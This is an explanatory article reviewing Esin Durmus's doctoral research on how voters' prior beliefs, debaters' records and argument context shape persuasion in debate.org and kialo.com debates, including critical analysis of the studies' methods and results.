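# Esin Durmus's doctoral research on prior beliefs and persuasion in online debates

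## The research question and the debate.org data

Esin Durmus is a computer scientist who studied persuasion in online debates for her doctorate at Cornell University. Her advisor was Claire Cardie, who taught natural language processing there. Durmus's field, computational argumentation, uses software to identify claims and premises in a text, estimate how convincing it is, or write new arguments. Her doctoral work began with a paper in 2018, and her 2021 dissertation, *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation*, brought it together.

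Durmus studied how much a reader's decision to side with one debater depends on the text of the debate, and how much on who the reader and the debater are.

The answer affects what a computer can learn from debates. If polite debaters win more often on a website but also tend to share the religion of most of its readers, a model trained only on the text will attribute to politeness a success that shared religion may explain. Statisticians call such a hidden third factor a confounder. Controlling for it requires information about the people involved as well as their words, and few collections of debates included such information before Durmus's work.

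### Biased readers and persuasive texts

Psychologists had been studying how prior beliefs affect people's judgment of evidence for decades. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, and rated how well each was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

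The experiment is also famous for a stronger claim, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, but that claim has held up less well. The students reported their own change of attitude, and the experiment had no comparison group that read something else. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. Durmus's question depends only on the weaker result, that prior opinion affects how people rate an argument, because a vote on a debate website is largely a rating.

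Computational researchers had mostly studied the text of arguments. Tan and colleagues (2016) analysed ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Successful replies tended to be long and to use different content words from the original post, and the chance of persuasion fell almost to zero after four exchanges. Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied Oxford-style debates, in which the audience votes before and after the debate, and found that the side better at taking up its opponents' points was more likely to win. Both studies considered how speakers interacted, but neither had profiles of the people judging the arguments.

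Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, came closest to filling that gap. They gave 637 online workers a short personality test and asked for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control. The workers then read either a balanced summary or a short web forum exchange that was factual or emotional in tone, and answered the same question again. People who started near neutral moved by 0.51 points on average and people with entrenched views by 0.43, a small but statistically significant difference.

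Personality also mattered, but the paper's abstract and introduction differ on how. According to the abstract, conscientious, open and agreeable people were all more convinced by emotional arguments, while the introduction describes agreeable people as more persuaded by factual exchanges. Durmus's dissertation repeats the introduction's version.

Lukin and colleagues also drew on social psychology to argue that persuasion depends on the argument, its source and its audience, a division Durmus adopted. Their experiment varied the argument and measured characteristics of the audience. To study the source as well, Durmus needed debates in which both the speakers and the audience had profiles.

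### What the corpus contains

Durmus's data came from debate.org, a website where two users could argue a claim over several rounds and other users could vote on the result. *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes the full collection of 78,376 debates from October 2007 to November 2017, with 199,210 votes, 606,102 comments and the profiles of 45,348 users. The debates fall into 23 categories, most commonly politics, religion and society.

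User profiles set the collection apart. An earlier crawl of the site, made in 2017 for an argument search engine, held 28,045 debates but no profiles, according to Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2024) in *PAKT*. Debate.org users could list their age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, party, political ideology and religion. They could also give their position on 48 "big issues" chosen by the site's editors, ranging from abortion and the death penalty to the gold standard. The options were in favour, against, no opinion, undecided or not saying. The site added a record of each user's activity. One user whose profile Durmus reproduces had taken part in 296 debates, won 225 and cast 1,124 votes on other people's debates.

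The project's first paper, *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018), used an earlier and smaller collection of 67,315 debates, 198,759 votes and 36,294 users. The later collection has 11,061 more debates but only 451 more votes, so if it simply extends the earlier one, the added debates had almost no voters. In that case, the experiments are little affected because they need votes, but the total of 78,376 debates overstates how much usable evidence the corpus holds.

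### One debate, from first round to vote

In each debate on debate.org, one debater, labelled PRO, supported a claim and the other, CON, opposed it. Each had one turn per round. The site allowed up to five rounds, and most debates had at least three. One three-round debate, on the claim "Preschool is a waste of time", drew 39 comments. In the first round, PRO argued that a child would do better to spend the year with a full-time parent and would learn very little at preschool. CON replied that the right school can be an excellent resource for a parent, and that children need somewhere to meet other children.

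Any user could then vote. A voter said which side they agreed with before the debate and which side after it, and then compared the debaters on four counts, naming one of them or declaring a tie:

| Question to the voter | Points |
|---|---|
| Who had better conduct? | 1 |
| Who had better spelling and grammar? | 1 |
| Who made more convincing arguments? | 3 |
| Who used the most reliable sources? | 2 |

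A tie on any question gives neither debater points, so one voter can award a debater anything from 0 to 7. A voter can find CON's arguments more convincing and still give PRO the higher score, because conduct, spelling and sources together are worth four points and arguments are worth only three.

The example ballot in the dissertation is a single form, filled in after the debate, with the "before" and "after" positions on adjacent lines. If voters generally answered both at the same time, they gave the "before" position from memory, and those who had just been persuaded may not have remembered it accurately.

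### Two definitions of winning

In their experiments on prior beliefs, Durmus and Cardie used two ways of determining a debate's winner from the ballots. The first was the site's own method, which gave the win to the debater with the higher point total. The second gave it to the debater who changed more voters' stances in their favor.

These can disagree. Take five invented voters:

| Voter | Agreed with before | Agreed with after | Points for PRO | Points for CON |
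|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PRO | PRO | 7 | 0 |
| B | PRO | PRO | 5 | 0 |
| C | CON | CON | 0 | 3 |
| D | Tie | CON | 2 | 3 |
| E | PRO | CON | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **9** |

PRO wins 15 to 9 on points, but 12 of its 15 points come from A and B, who agreed with PRO from the start. Only D and E changed their position, and both moved to CON, so CON wins two to none on stance change.

Stance change is closer to what most people mean by persuasion, but it leaves out everyone who kept their position, including a firm opponent who became somewhat less firm. Points use data from every voter but don't separate admiration for an argument from agreement with its conclusion.

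In practice the two measures overlap. Durmus and Cardie found that, of the four scored questions, the one about convincing arguments correlated most strongly with both total points and winning over more voters. The correlation with total points is partly automatic, since that question supplies three of the seven points.

Later users of the corpus have sometimes determined the winner by a third method, counting only the answers about convincing arguments. "Who won" therefore does not always mean the same thing in different papers.

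### How the predictions work

Durmus tested her ideas by checking whether they helped predict votes. If shared religion matters to voters, for example, a model given the religions of the voter and the debaters should predict votes more accurately than a model without that information.

Her debate.org experiments relied mainly on logistic regression, one of the simplest models for a choice between two outcomes. Each feature, such as the length of PRO's text or whether the voter shares PRO's ideology, becomes a number $x$. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

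$$p(\text{PRO wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 1 gives about 73%. Training finds weights that fit known outcomes, with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. A positive weight means that the feature is associated with PRO winning, but it doesn't show that the feature caused the win.

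Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right, and a fair test has to use cases the model hasn't seen. In the 2018 paper, Durmus and Cardie used cross-validation to do this. They split the data into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

A model's accuracy is judged against the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. In the prediction study published with the corpus, this baseline was 57.23%, so a model with 60% accuracy there was only slightly better.

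The baseline also depends on which debates are selected. *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024), which reuses the corpus, keeps only longer debates with at least five voters and counts the voters' answers about which side made more convincing arguments. CON won 65% of these debates, so a model could reach 65% accuracy by always answering "CON".

### Limits of the data

The largest problem is that most debates have few votes. The average is about two and a half per debate. Many debates have none, and by Durmus's count only around 21,000, roughly a quarter, have three or more. Researchers then also have to filter for length, ties and forfeits. Durmus and Cardie were left with 1,635 debates, about 2% of the total, for their 2019 prediction study.

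The profiles also have gaps, because every field was optional, and nobody checked the answers. The five most common political labels in the dissertation's chart, from conservative to moderate, cover about 8,460 of the 45,348 users. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which reused the corpus to test AI models, reports that most of the demographic data is missing. Experiments that depend on ideology can therefore only use people who chose to declare one, and ideology may well matter more to them than to other users.

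The users also differ from the general public. Durmus describes participation as highly skewed towards Americans and warns that even the American users may not be representative. Atheists are the largest religious group in her chart, with 3,731 users, compared with 2,639 who chose "Christian" and 1,444 who chose "Catholic". Most debaters took part in a single debate, while around 2,000 took part in more than ten.

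Some of the debates are poorly suited to research. Rescala and colleagues selected 1,032 debates from the politics category that met their requirements for length, balance and votes, then discarded 199 of them because they were trolling, filed in the wrong category or impossible to restate as a clear claim. For example, PRO's position is unclear from a title like "A Debate On The Electoral College".

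The most awkward limit for the research question is that voters chose what to read, whereas Lukin and colleagues decided which argument each participant saw. A debate.org user might open a debate because the topic made them angry or because a friend was in it, and could look at both debaters' profiles before voting. When a Christian voter sides with a Christian debater, the corpus records their shared religion but not the reason for the vote. The voter may have found that debater's arguments better, noticed the profile, or turned up to support an ally.

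Voters often disagreed about the same debate. In the 833 political debates that Rescala and colleagues kept, a single voter's choice of the more convincing side (PRO, CON or tie) matched the majority's only 60.69% of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or chance, but differences between voters could also explain much of it.

Debate.org closed in June 2022 because of low activity, as Plenz and colleagues report, so researchers can no longer use the site to collect more data, fill in missing profiles or ask voters why they changed their minds. The site had 81,800 debates a few months before it closed, so Durmus's corpus preserves nearly all of what it ever held. Researchers can still download the corpus and re-analyse the votes. It comes as one file of debates and one of users, under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use.

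## The voter's prior beliefs

In their 2018 paper, Durmus and Cardie compared how well the words of a debate and the voter's prior beliefs explain votes on debate.org. They concluded that prior beliefs matter more. The evidence for this is strong when the outcome is the points a voter gave, but much weaker when it is a change of opinion.

### Measuring beliefs from a profile

Durmus and Cardie defined prior beliefs as the political and religious ideologies that users declared on their profiles, such as "liberal" or "atheist". They also used users' answers on the 48 big issues, which give more detail about a person's opinions. Neither measure records what a voter thought about the claim under debate, unless that claim was one of the big issues.

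To compare two users, Durmus and Cardie turned each answer into four numbers, one each for in favor, against, no opinion and undecided. The option the user chose gets a 1 and the other three get a 0. They dropped anyone who answered "not saying" on any issue, so each remaining user has a list of 192 numbers, with a single 1 for each of the 48 issues.

Opinion similarity is the cosine similarity between two of these lists. An invented example with three issues shows how it works:

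| Issue | Voter | Debater | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against (0, 1, 0, 0) | Against (0, 1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Death penalty | In favor (1, 0, 0, 0) | Against (0, 1, 0, 0) | No |
| Gun rights | Undecided (0, 0, 0, 1) | Undecided (0, 0, 0, 1) | Yes |

Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. A multiplication gives 1 only where the answers match, so the sum here is 2. Each list contains three ones and therefore has length √3, which makes the similarity 2/(√3 × √3), or 2/3. With 48 issues and $m$ matching answers, the formula becomes

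$$\text{similarity} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{48}\,\sqrt{48}} = \frac{m}{48}$$

Opinion similarity is the share of issues on which two users gave the same answer. It is a rough measure because the gold standard counts as much as abortion, and someone who is undecided about the death penalty is as far from a supporter as an opponent is.

Even so, the answers predict ideology well. A logistic regression that used only answers on the big issues told conservatives from liberals with 92.43% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 57.70%. For atheists and Christians, the accuracy was 82.81%, against a baseline of 52.70%.

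These figures come from an unusual group of users. Durmus and Cardie had complete answers from only 740 of the roughly 4,500 conservatives and liberals in the full corpus. Christians also outnumbered atheists in their test, although the corpus has more atheists. People who answered every question may hold more consistent views than those who didn't.

### Two prediction tasks

Durmus and Cardie then set up two tasks, each of which predicts the decision of a single voter.

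Task 1 uses debates between people of different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian. It includes only voters who shared one debater's ideology and whose position changed during the debate. The model predicts which debater convinced them.

Task 2 uses debates between a conservative and a liberal. It includes every conservative or liberal voter, whether or not they changed their mind, and the model predicts which debater each voter gave more points to.

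Durmus and Cardie ran Task 1 on debates in the Religion category and Task 2 on debates in the Politics category, then ran both tasks on all topics. They expected voters to favor the debater who shared their ideology, especially when the topic was related to that ideology.

The user features were opinion similarity and whether the voter shared each debater's political or religious ideology. The linguistic features came from each debater's full text and included its length, word choice, politeness, sentiment, pronouns, swear words and references to evidence. The best results for each type of feature were:

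| Task and topics | Majority baseline | User features | Linguistic features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (stance change), Religion | 56.10% | 65.37% | 65.37% | 66.42% |
| Task 1 (stance change), all topics | 57.31% | 62.97% | 61.01% | 65.74% |
| Task 2 (points), Politics | 50.91% | 80.40% | 59.60% | 81.81% |
| Task 2 (points), all topics | 51.75% | 73.96% | 56.88% | 75.20% |

By design, every voter shared the relevant ideology with exactly one debater, so a model that uses only this match can do little more than pick the like-minded debater each time. Its 80.40% accuracy in Politics therefore means that about four in five voters gave more points to the debater who shared their ideology. In Religion, about two in three voters who changed their position moved towards the debater who shared their ideology.

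### Does belief matter more than language?

User features predicted the points voters awarded better than linguistic features did, by 21 percentage points in Politics and 17 across all topics. For stance change, user features led by two percentage points across all topics, and the two sets tied in Religion, where Durmus and Cardie had expected religious belief to matter most.

The small differences in Task 1 are hard to interpret. Durmus and Cardie don't report how many voters each task contains, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They also tried many combinations of features and reported the successful ones, which tends to inflate the best scores. In Religion, the best linguistic features were personal pronouns and connotation (the positive or negative associations of words). Adding both to the religious match lowered accuracy to 64.37%, while adding connotation alone raised it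 to 66.42%.

There is good reason to expect larger effects in Task 2, because debaters also receive points from voters who agreed with them from the start. But the contrast between the tasks doesn't prove that the choice of outcome explains the difference, because the tasks also differ in the ideology they use and the voters they include.

Durmus and Cardie suggest that prior beliefs may make people resist changing their minds. Task 1 can't test this because it includes only people who changed their minds.

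The case for including user features doesn't depend on which type of feature predicts better. On its own, politeness predicted points across all topics with 55.00% accuracy, about three percentage points above the baseline, but it was not among the features that improved a model with opinion similarity. Politeness may therefore have been predictive partly because it correlated with shared opinions, although an effect this small could also be due to chance.

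### The limit on predicting from text alone

Durmus and Cardie calculated the highest accuracy that a model using only the text could reach in each experiment. If two people vote PRO on a debate and one votes CON, the model has to make the same prediction for all three because the text is identical. Its best choice is PRO, which is right for two of them. A model that also uses the voters' ideologies could get all three right.

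The paper's strongest result is in Politics, where this ceiling was 75.35% and user features reached 80.40%. User features therefore did better than any model that ignores the voter could, including one using the experiment's linguistic features. Across all topics in Task 2, user features achieved 73.96%, slightly below the ceiling of 74.53%.

In Task 1, the ceilings were 92.86% for Religion and 95.77% for all topics, while the linguistic features reached only 65.37% and 61.01%, so a better text model could in principle have done much better. The ceilings are probably so high because few debates had more than one eligible voter who changed position, which left little opportunity for voters in the same debate to disagree.

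A low ceiling shows that people disagreed about the same text, but it doesn't show that they ignored it. A conservative and a liberal could both read a debate carefully and be impressed by different arguments. The 2018 models could not represent this difference because they gave each linguistic feature the same weight for all voters.

Later work suggests the linguistic features were also too simple. Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, predicted which side more voters found convincing in 2,606 debates from the same site. Logistic regression with the older linguistic and user features reached 67.41% accuracy, against a baseline of 62.62%. A neural network reached 77.28% without any information about the voters. It processed each debate turn by turn, using the language model BERT and automatic labels for each sentence, such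 as fact, value judgment or personal testimony.

Li and colleagues also found that adding user features did not improve the accuracy of a logistic regression that already had the linguistic features and the sentence labels. Accuracy was 70.48% without user features and 70.44% with them.

Their experiment doesn't overturn the Politics result, because they predicted the overall verdict on a debate and left out ties and debates decided by a single vote. These choices remove much of the disagreement between voters that ideology helps explain. But the gain from a better text model means the 2018 scores understate how much language can predict.

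### Why shared ideology predicts votes

Even the Politics result has several possible explanations. A conservative voter might have trusted a debater who identified as conservative in their profile. The debater might have argued from premises the voter already accepted, for example by using scripture to argue against abortion when the voter was a Christian. Or the voter may have agreed with the debater's side before reading the debate.

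The first explanation is about who the speaker is, while the other two are about what the speaker argued. A feature that records shared ideology can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, give a reason to take the content of the arguments seriously. They predicted about 60,000 decisions by 1,131 frequent voters on debate.org. A model that used a debater's positions on the big issues was 61.1% accurate, compared with 58.1% for one that used the words of the debate. They describe these positions as "a proxy for the content", because debaters often argue for what they believe. If so, measuring how well a voter's beliefs match a debater's also partly measures how well they match the argument.

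Kornilova and colleagues' model estimated voters' positions from their voting records, without using their profiles, and those positions clearly separated liberals from conservatives. The researchers read this as support for the 2018 finding that prior beliefs matter. It is good evidence that people vote along ideological lines, but it doesn't show whether voters were responding to the debater or to the side the debater argued.

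Voters' profiles also help predict which side they agreed with before a debate. Rescala and colleagues trained a conventional machine learning model on voters' traits and big-issue answers for debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. It predicted voters' prior agreement correctly 58.25% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three options. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) found in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* that, for political and religious claims, demographic details, including declared ideology, accounted for most of the success in predicting a user's position.

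Durmus and Cardie could have tested this explanation in Task 2, because every ballot records the voter's position before the debate. They didn't include that position as a feature. If shared ideology still predicted points among voters with the same starting position, prior agreement could not be the whole explanation.

Task 1 is a partial check on the effect of prior agreement, because voters who moved to PRO's side did not, by their own account, agree with PRO beforehand. Among these voters, the large advantage of user features disappeared, as one would expect if prior agreement produced much of the gap in Task 2. Shared religion still predicted the direction of change better than the baseline, so prior agreement probably isn't the only factor.

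Separating the effect of trust from the effect of content requires an experiment. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues to see whether American partisans were less receptive when their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position influenced their attitudes but didn't make them discount the arguments against it (MIT Sloan, 2023). Loyalty and argument can evidently both influence attitudes, at least in a survey about party leaders.

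Durmus acknowledges in her dissertation that the debate.org findings are correlational and don't imply causation. She adds that her method doesn't account for debating experience, education and other characteristics at the same time.

### Undecided voters and voters who switched sides

In *Persuasion of the Undecided*, Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019) looked only at people who had changed their position. They separated 4,360 votes by people who were undecided and then chose a side from 2,642 votes by people who switched sides. As in Task 1, the model predicted which debater had convinced the voter.

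They kept the linguistic features from 2018 and added to the information about voters. The new audience features were gender, how many big issues the voter had a firm opinion on, and how often the voter had changed position in other debates. The results were:

| Features | Undecided voters | Voters who switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 57.43% | 59.42% |
| Audience features | 61.47% | 61.54% |
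| Linguistic features | 66.95% | 66.65% |
| Both | 69.01% | 67.22% |

This time language did better than audience features by more than five points in each group. Longpré and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the 2018 paper found otherwise because it used only political and religious debates. That can't be the full explanation, since the 2018 paper also reports results for all topics, and user features did slightly better in those too.

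The choice of voters and debates is a more likely cause. In the 2018 study, the debaters always had different ideologies and the voter shared one of them, so the matching feature always favored one debater. Longpré and colleagues describe no such requirement. Many of their voters may have shared an ideology with both debaters or neither, or may not have declared one, which would give the model less information. They also used all the linguistic features together, while the best linguistic result for stance change across all topics in 2018 came from length alone.

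This result is important for the debate about belief and language, but Durmus's dissertation omits it. Her summary of the study gives the number of voters and discusses which features mattered, but doesn't include the accuracies or the finding that language did better.

Audience features were still useful, particularly for undecided voters. Adding them to the linguistic features raised accuracy by 2.06 points for undecided voters, or about 90 more correct predictions, and by 0.57 points for voters who switched, or about 15 more. Opinion similarity was the most useful audience feature for both groups. Many voters who called themselves undecided may already have been leaning one way, and Longpré and colleagues cite research that found the same in elections.

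They also make the more ambitious claim that undecided voters respond more to an argument's content and decided voters more to its style. They infer this from the linguistic features missing from the best model for each group. The model for undecided voters did not include citations, references to the opponent or swear words, which they class as style. The model for voters who switched sides did not include modal verbs such as "should", words expressing subjective feeling, or two- and three-word phrases, which they class as content.

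The differences are too small to support this. Leaving out the three style features improved accuracy for undecided voters from 69.01% to 69.17%, which is about seven votes out of 4,360. Removing swear words alone changed the result for voters who switched by 0.02 points, or roughly half a vote. Leaving out the content features improved the result for that group by about one point, but the authors chose the best combination after seeing how each one performed, and they report no significance test for the difference.

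The choice of individual words, which they treat as content, was the most useful linguistic feature in both groups, and this also counts against their reading. Removing it lowered the linguistic model's score by 1.70 points for undecided voters and 2.11 for those who switched, so it mattered at least as much to the second group, who were supposed to care more about style. And because the feature covered at most 50 terms, it could capture very little of what people argued in thousands of debates on different topics.

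The division of features into content and style is uncertain. Longpré and colleagues first group modal verbs and swear words together as "lexical" features, but when they interpret the results, they count modal verbs as content and swear words as style. Someone who sorted the features differently could reach a different conclusion from the same numbers.

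## The debater's record and the context of a claim

Durmus also studied two influences besides the voter's beliefs and the argument's wording. One is the debater's history on the site, which predicted wins better than simple measures of the text did, although a good record may itself reflect good writing. The other is the chain of earlier claims an argument responds to, which modestly improved a model's predictions of how people would rate the argument.

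### Predicting wins from a debater's record

Alongside the corpus, Durmus and Cardie published a study that predicted which debater would get more points. They left out forfeited debates, ties and debates with fewer than five voters. They also required at least three rounds, with at least 20 sentences from each debater in every round. This left 1,635 debates.

For each debate, they counted the two debaters' previous debates and calculated what share they had won. They also compared the debaters' profiles with the voters' and mapped who had commented and voted on whose debates up to that point.

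| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 57.23% |
| Number of earlier debates | 63.54% |
| Share of earlier debates won | 65.78% |
| Similarity to the voters | 62.52% |
| Social network | 62.93% |
| All user features | 68.43% |
| Length of the text | 58.45% |
| All linguistic features | 60.28% |
| User and linguistic features | 71.35% |

A debater's past success alone predicted the winner better than all the linguistic features together. Durmus and Cardie suggest that success may depend more on the debaters and their social interactions than on the language of the debate.

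But a winning record partly reflects how well a debater wrote in the past. Someone who argues clearly will tend to win, and their record may capture that skill better than a count of polite phrases in a single debate. It may also reflect reputation, loyal voters or weak opponents. The 20-sentence minimum probably put the linguistic features at a further disadvantage, because it removed the very short texts that are easiest to tell from serious efforts.

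The linguistic model got 44% of the debates that the user model missed right, which Durmus and Cardie take as a sign that the two kinds of information complement each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the linguistic model got 60% of all debates right and so did worse than usual on the ones the user model missed. Adding linguistic information still raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points, or about 48 debates.

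Experienced debaters won more often, and Durmus and Cardie think these debaters had probably learned strategies and adjusted to the site's norms. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on ChangeMyView, where members who had made more attempts to change people's views had a higher success rate. But among those with at least 16 attempts, the success rate did not rise over time. They may have been good from the start, or they may have improved but moved on to harder posts.

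### Which debaters succeed later

In *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) looked at a debater's whole time on the site. They defined success as the share of their debates that a user won. They counted users who won at least 70% as successful and those who won at most 30% as unsuccessful.

Durmus's study split each user's time on the site into three stages. The first stage supplied the user's early record, and the two later stages determined whether the user was successful. A model then received a pair of debaters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and had to pick the successful one.

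The two debaters in each of the 2,154 pairs had taken part in the same number of debates, so the model could not use experience to tell them apart. In 957 pairs, both had won at most 30% of their debates in the first stage, and the model had to identify the one who improved. In another 700, both had won at least 70% in that stage, and the model had to identify the one who stayed successful.

The social features covered participation (such as comments, votes and poll answers), friendships and a "voter network". In this network, an arrow runs from each voter to every debater whose debates they voted in, whichever side they preferred. It shows how many people voted in a user's debates and how many debaters that user judged. Durmus and Cardie also gave each user two scores with HITS, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages:

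$$\text{authority}(y) = \sum_{x \text{ voted in } y\text{'s debates}} \text{hub}(x)$$

$$\text{hub}(x) = \sum_{x \text{ voted in } y\text{'s debates}} \text{authority}(y)$$

Users have a high hub score if they vote in the debates of prominent debaters. They have a high authority score if people who often vote in those debates also vote in theirs. Because each score depends on the other, the algorithm starts with equal values, then repeatedly recalculates and rescales them until they settle. Successful users had significantly higher hub scores on average.

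The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. For any one outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The overall score here is the average of the F1 scores for each outcome, weighted by how common the outcome is. A model that always picks the first debater is right about half the time. Its F1 is about 68 for "first debater" and 0 for "second debater", which gives an overall score of about 35.

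| Features | Same number of debates | Both initially unsuccessful | Both initially successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.95 | 35.16 | 35.46 |
| Early success | 63.63 | 52.10 | 36.04 |
| Similarity to voters | 59.44 | 52.68 | 53.94 |
| Voter network | 70.20 | 69.65 | 61.44 |
| All social interaction | 72.12 | 71.38 | 66.97 |
| Number of words | 69.97 | 64.41 | 66.29 |
| Debater's own language | 72.64 | 64.24 | 68.10 |
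| Best combination | 81.61 | 78.05 | 73.43 |

The best combination used social interaction, the debater's own language, and how many words the debater shared with the opponent's previous statement.

According to the paper's abstract, social interactions play the most important role in success. The results clearly support this only for debaters who started badly, where social features scored seven points higher than language features. For pairs matched only on the number of debates, language features scored half a point higher, which is well within the variation between test runs. Language features also scored slightly higher for debaters who started well.

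### Did the network come before the success?

A voter network used to predict later success should contain only votes from the first stage. Durmus and Cardie separate the stages when they calculate win rates, but they give no time period for the votes, friendships, comments or text. If these features cover a user's whole time on the site, they overlap with the period in which success is measured. The link between a user's voter network and success may then exist because winning attracted voters.

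The formula for success counts every debate a user took part in, but many debates on the site had no votes and therefore no winner. A debater whose debates received no votes would count as unsuccessful, and the voter network would show that nobody had voted in them. Durmus and Cardie don't mention removing debates without votes.

The study of 1,635 debates avoided both problems because it used only earlier network activity and required five voters. Its network features beat the baseline by less than six points. The two tasks are too different to compare their scores directly, but this smaller gain is better evidence of what network features can predict in advance.

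The language features have the same timing problem. In the first two groups, the number of words did nearly as well as all the features of a debater's own language. Durmus and Cardie suggest that longer texts may explain points more fully. But they don't mention excluding forfeits from this study, and debaters who give up write less and usually lose.

They also found that successful debaters used a less varied vocabulary, perhaps because these debaters specialized in fewer topics. The measure of variety was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so the finding may be another effect of length.

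Durmus cautions in her dissertation that debaters may do better over time because they stick to topics they are comfortable with or choose opponents they expect to beat. A rising win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become better at arguing.

Participation was the most predictive group of social features for debaters who started well, with an F1 of 67.88. Durmus and Cardie suggest that staying active helps people remain successful, but people who start losing may also lose interest in the site.

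### The context of a claim on kialo.com

A debate.org vote covers an entire debate, so it can't show how the effect of one claim depends on the claims before it. To study this, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie used a different website, kialo.com, in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2019).

Kialo users build each discussion together as an argument tree. The thesis is the root, and every other claim supports or opposes one earlier claim, called its parent. Each branch is a separate line of argument. *GraphNLI* (2022), which also uses Kialo data, describes a strict moderation policy that requires every contribution to be a self-contained claim backed by reasoning.

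Users can vote on a claim's impact, from "no impact" to "very high impact", and can see the claims that lead to it. In one tree, the thesis is that physical torture of prisoners is an acceptable interrogation tool. One opposing claim is that harming a defenseless person is morally wrong, and most voters rated its impact very high. A claim supporting that objection is that state actors can't legitimately harm someone without due process, and most voters said it had low impact or none.

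Durmus and colleagues connect this to kairos, a term from classical rhetoric for how timely and appropriate an argument is. They define context more narrowly, as the sequence of claims along a line of argument. For the claim about state actors, the context is the thesis followed by the moral objection.

Some claims make little sense without their context. On Kialo, the claim "There is no evidence for this" was posted in reply to a parent claim that genetically modifying foods will cause health problems because our bodies are used to the current ones. Voters rated the reply as impactful, which a model could hardly predict from those six words alone.

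### Testing whether context helps

Durmus and colleagues collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 impact votes. They merged the five rating levels into three: not impactful, medium impact and impactful. They kept only claims with at least five votes where more than 60% of voters agreed on the merged rating. This left 7,386 claims, of which 58% were rated impactful.

Their main model was BERT, which Google had pre-trained on a large amount of text. BERT converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The researchers trained it further to predict a claim's rating and gave it three kinds of input:

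- To test a claim alone, they gave BERT only its text, preceded by a start marker. A final layer used the numbers for this marker to choose a rating.
- To add the parent, they supplied both texts with a separator between them.
- To add more context, they joined up to four earlier claims into one sequence, and labelled its words so that BERT could distinguish them from the claim it had to rate.

The F1 scores below weight the three ratings equally, so a model that always answers "impactful" scores only 24.55, even though it is right more than half the time.

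| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 24.55 |
| Linguistic features, without BERT | 35.42 |
| Votes on the parent claim, without BERT | 46.61 |
| BERT, claim alone | 51.53 |
| BERT, claim and parent | 54.00 |
| BERT, claim and two earlier claims | 55.18 |
| BERT, claim and three earlier claims | 55.98 |
| BERT, claim and four earlier claims | 55.72 |

Including three earlier claims raised the score by 4.45 points, a statistically significant gain. Including only the parent claim raised it by 2.47 points, which was not significant. More elaborate methods of combining the claims did worse than simply joining them, possibly because the dataset was too small to train those methods well.

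The gain is modest, and some of it may not come from using the line of argument. For claims directly below the thesis, the thesis is the only context, so the model trained with parents and the model trained with three earlier claims received the same text. Yet they scored 51.49 and 54.88 respectively on these claims. Durmus and colleagues suggest that training with more context helps a model represent claims better in general. Random variation could also explain part of the difference.

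Context may also reveal a claim's topic to the model. If users rate claims in some discussions more generously than in others, recognizing the thesis would help the model predict ratings even if the order of the argument didn't matter. Durmus and colleagues don't mention using different topics for training and testing, which would have prevented this shortcut.

The votes on a parent claim predicted the ratings of its replies fairly well, even when the model did not have the reply itself as input. This may be because a strong parent gives its replies more importance, but it may also be because the same generous voters rated both.

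Comparing ratings of the same claim in different places would give more direct evidence of the effect of context. Durmus and colleagues report that some claims received different ratings in different contexts, but they don't say how many. Different people may also have voted in each place, so these cases don't isolate the effect of context.

An impact vote doesn't measure persuasion in the sense of a changed opinion. Someone who has always opposed torture can rate the moral objection very highly without changing their mind. The dataset doesn't record voters' prior beliefs, so it can't show how often this happens. The 60% agreement rule makes this harder to study because it removed the claims voters disagreed about, where differences in belief may have mattered most. These were about half of the claims that had enough votes.

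### Later work on argument impact

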